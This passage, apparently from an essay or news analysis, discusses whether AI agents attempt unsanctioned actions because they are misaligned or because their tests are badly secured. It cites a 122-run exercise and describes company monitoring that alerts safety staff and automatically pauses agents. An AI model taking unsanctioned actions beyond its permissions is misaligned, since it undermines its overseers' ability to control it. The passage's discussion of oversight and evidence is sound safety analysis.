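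People with high estimates of extinction risk should lower them if agents attempt fewer unsanctioned actions as they become more capable, because that would suggest developers can train the fault away. AI Now's case would also be stronger if ordinary security contained increasingly capable agents for several years, or if the abilities the institute measures improved more slowly. A few clean tests would not be enough, because showing that a failure is rare takes thousands of varied, realistic runs. A single exercise of 122 runs can only show that a problem exists.

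AI companies may soon have much of the data needed to tell whether the trouble comes from the agents or from badly secured tests. OpenAI has introduced monitoring meant to alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and to pause the system automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic says it has built a similar tool. The companies would have to publish monthly figures for the alerts, with the number of runs, the model involved and the protections in place, and let an outsider check the logs. Otherwise the dispute would again be about whether to trust the companies.
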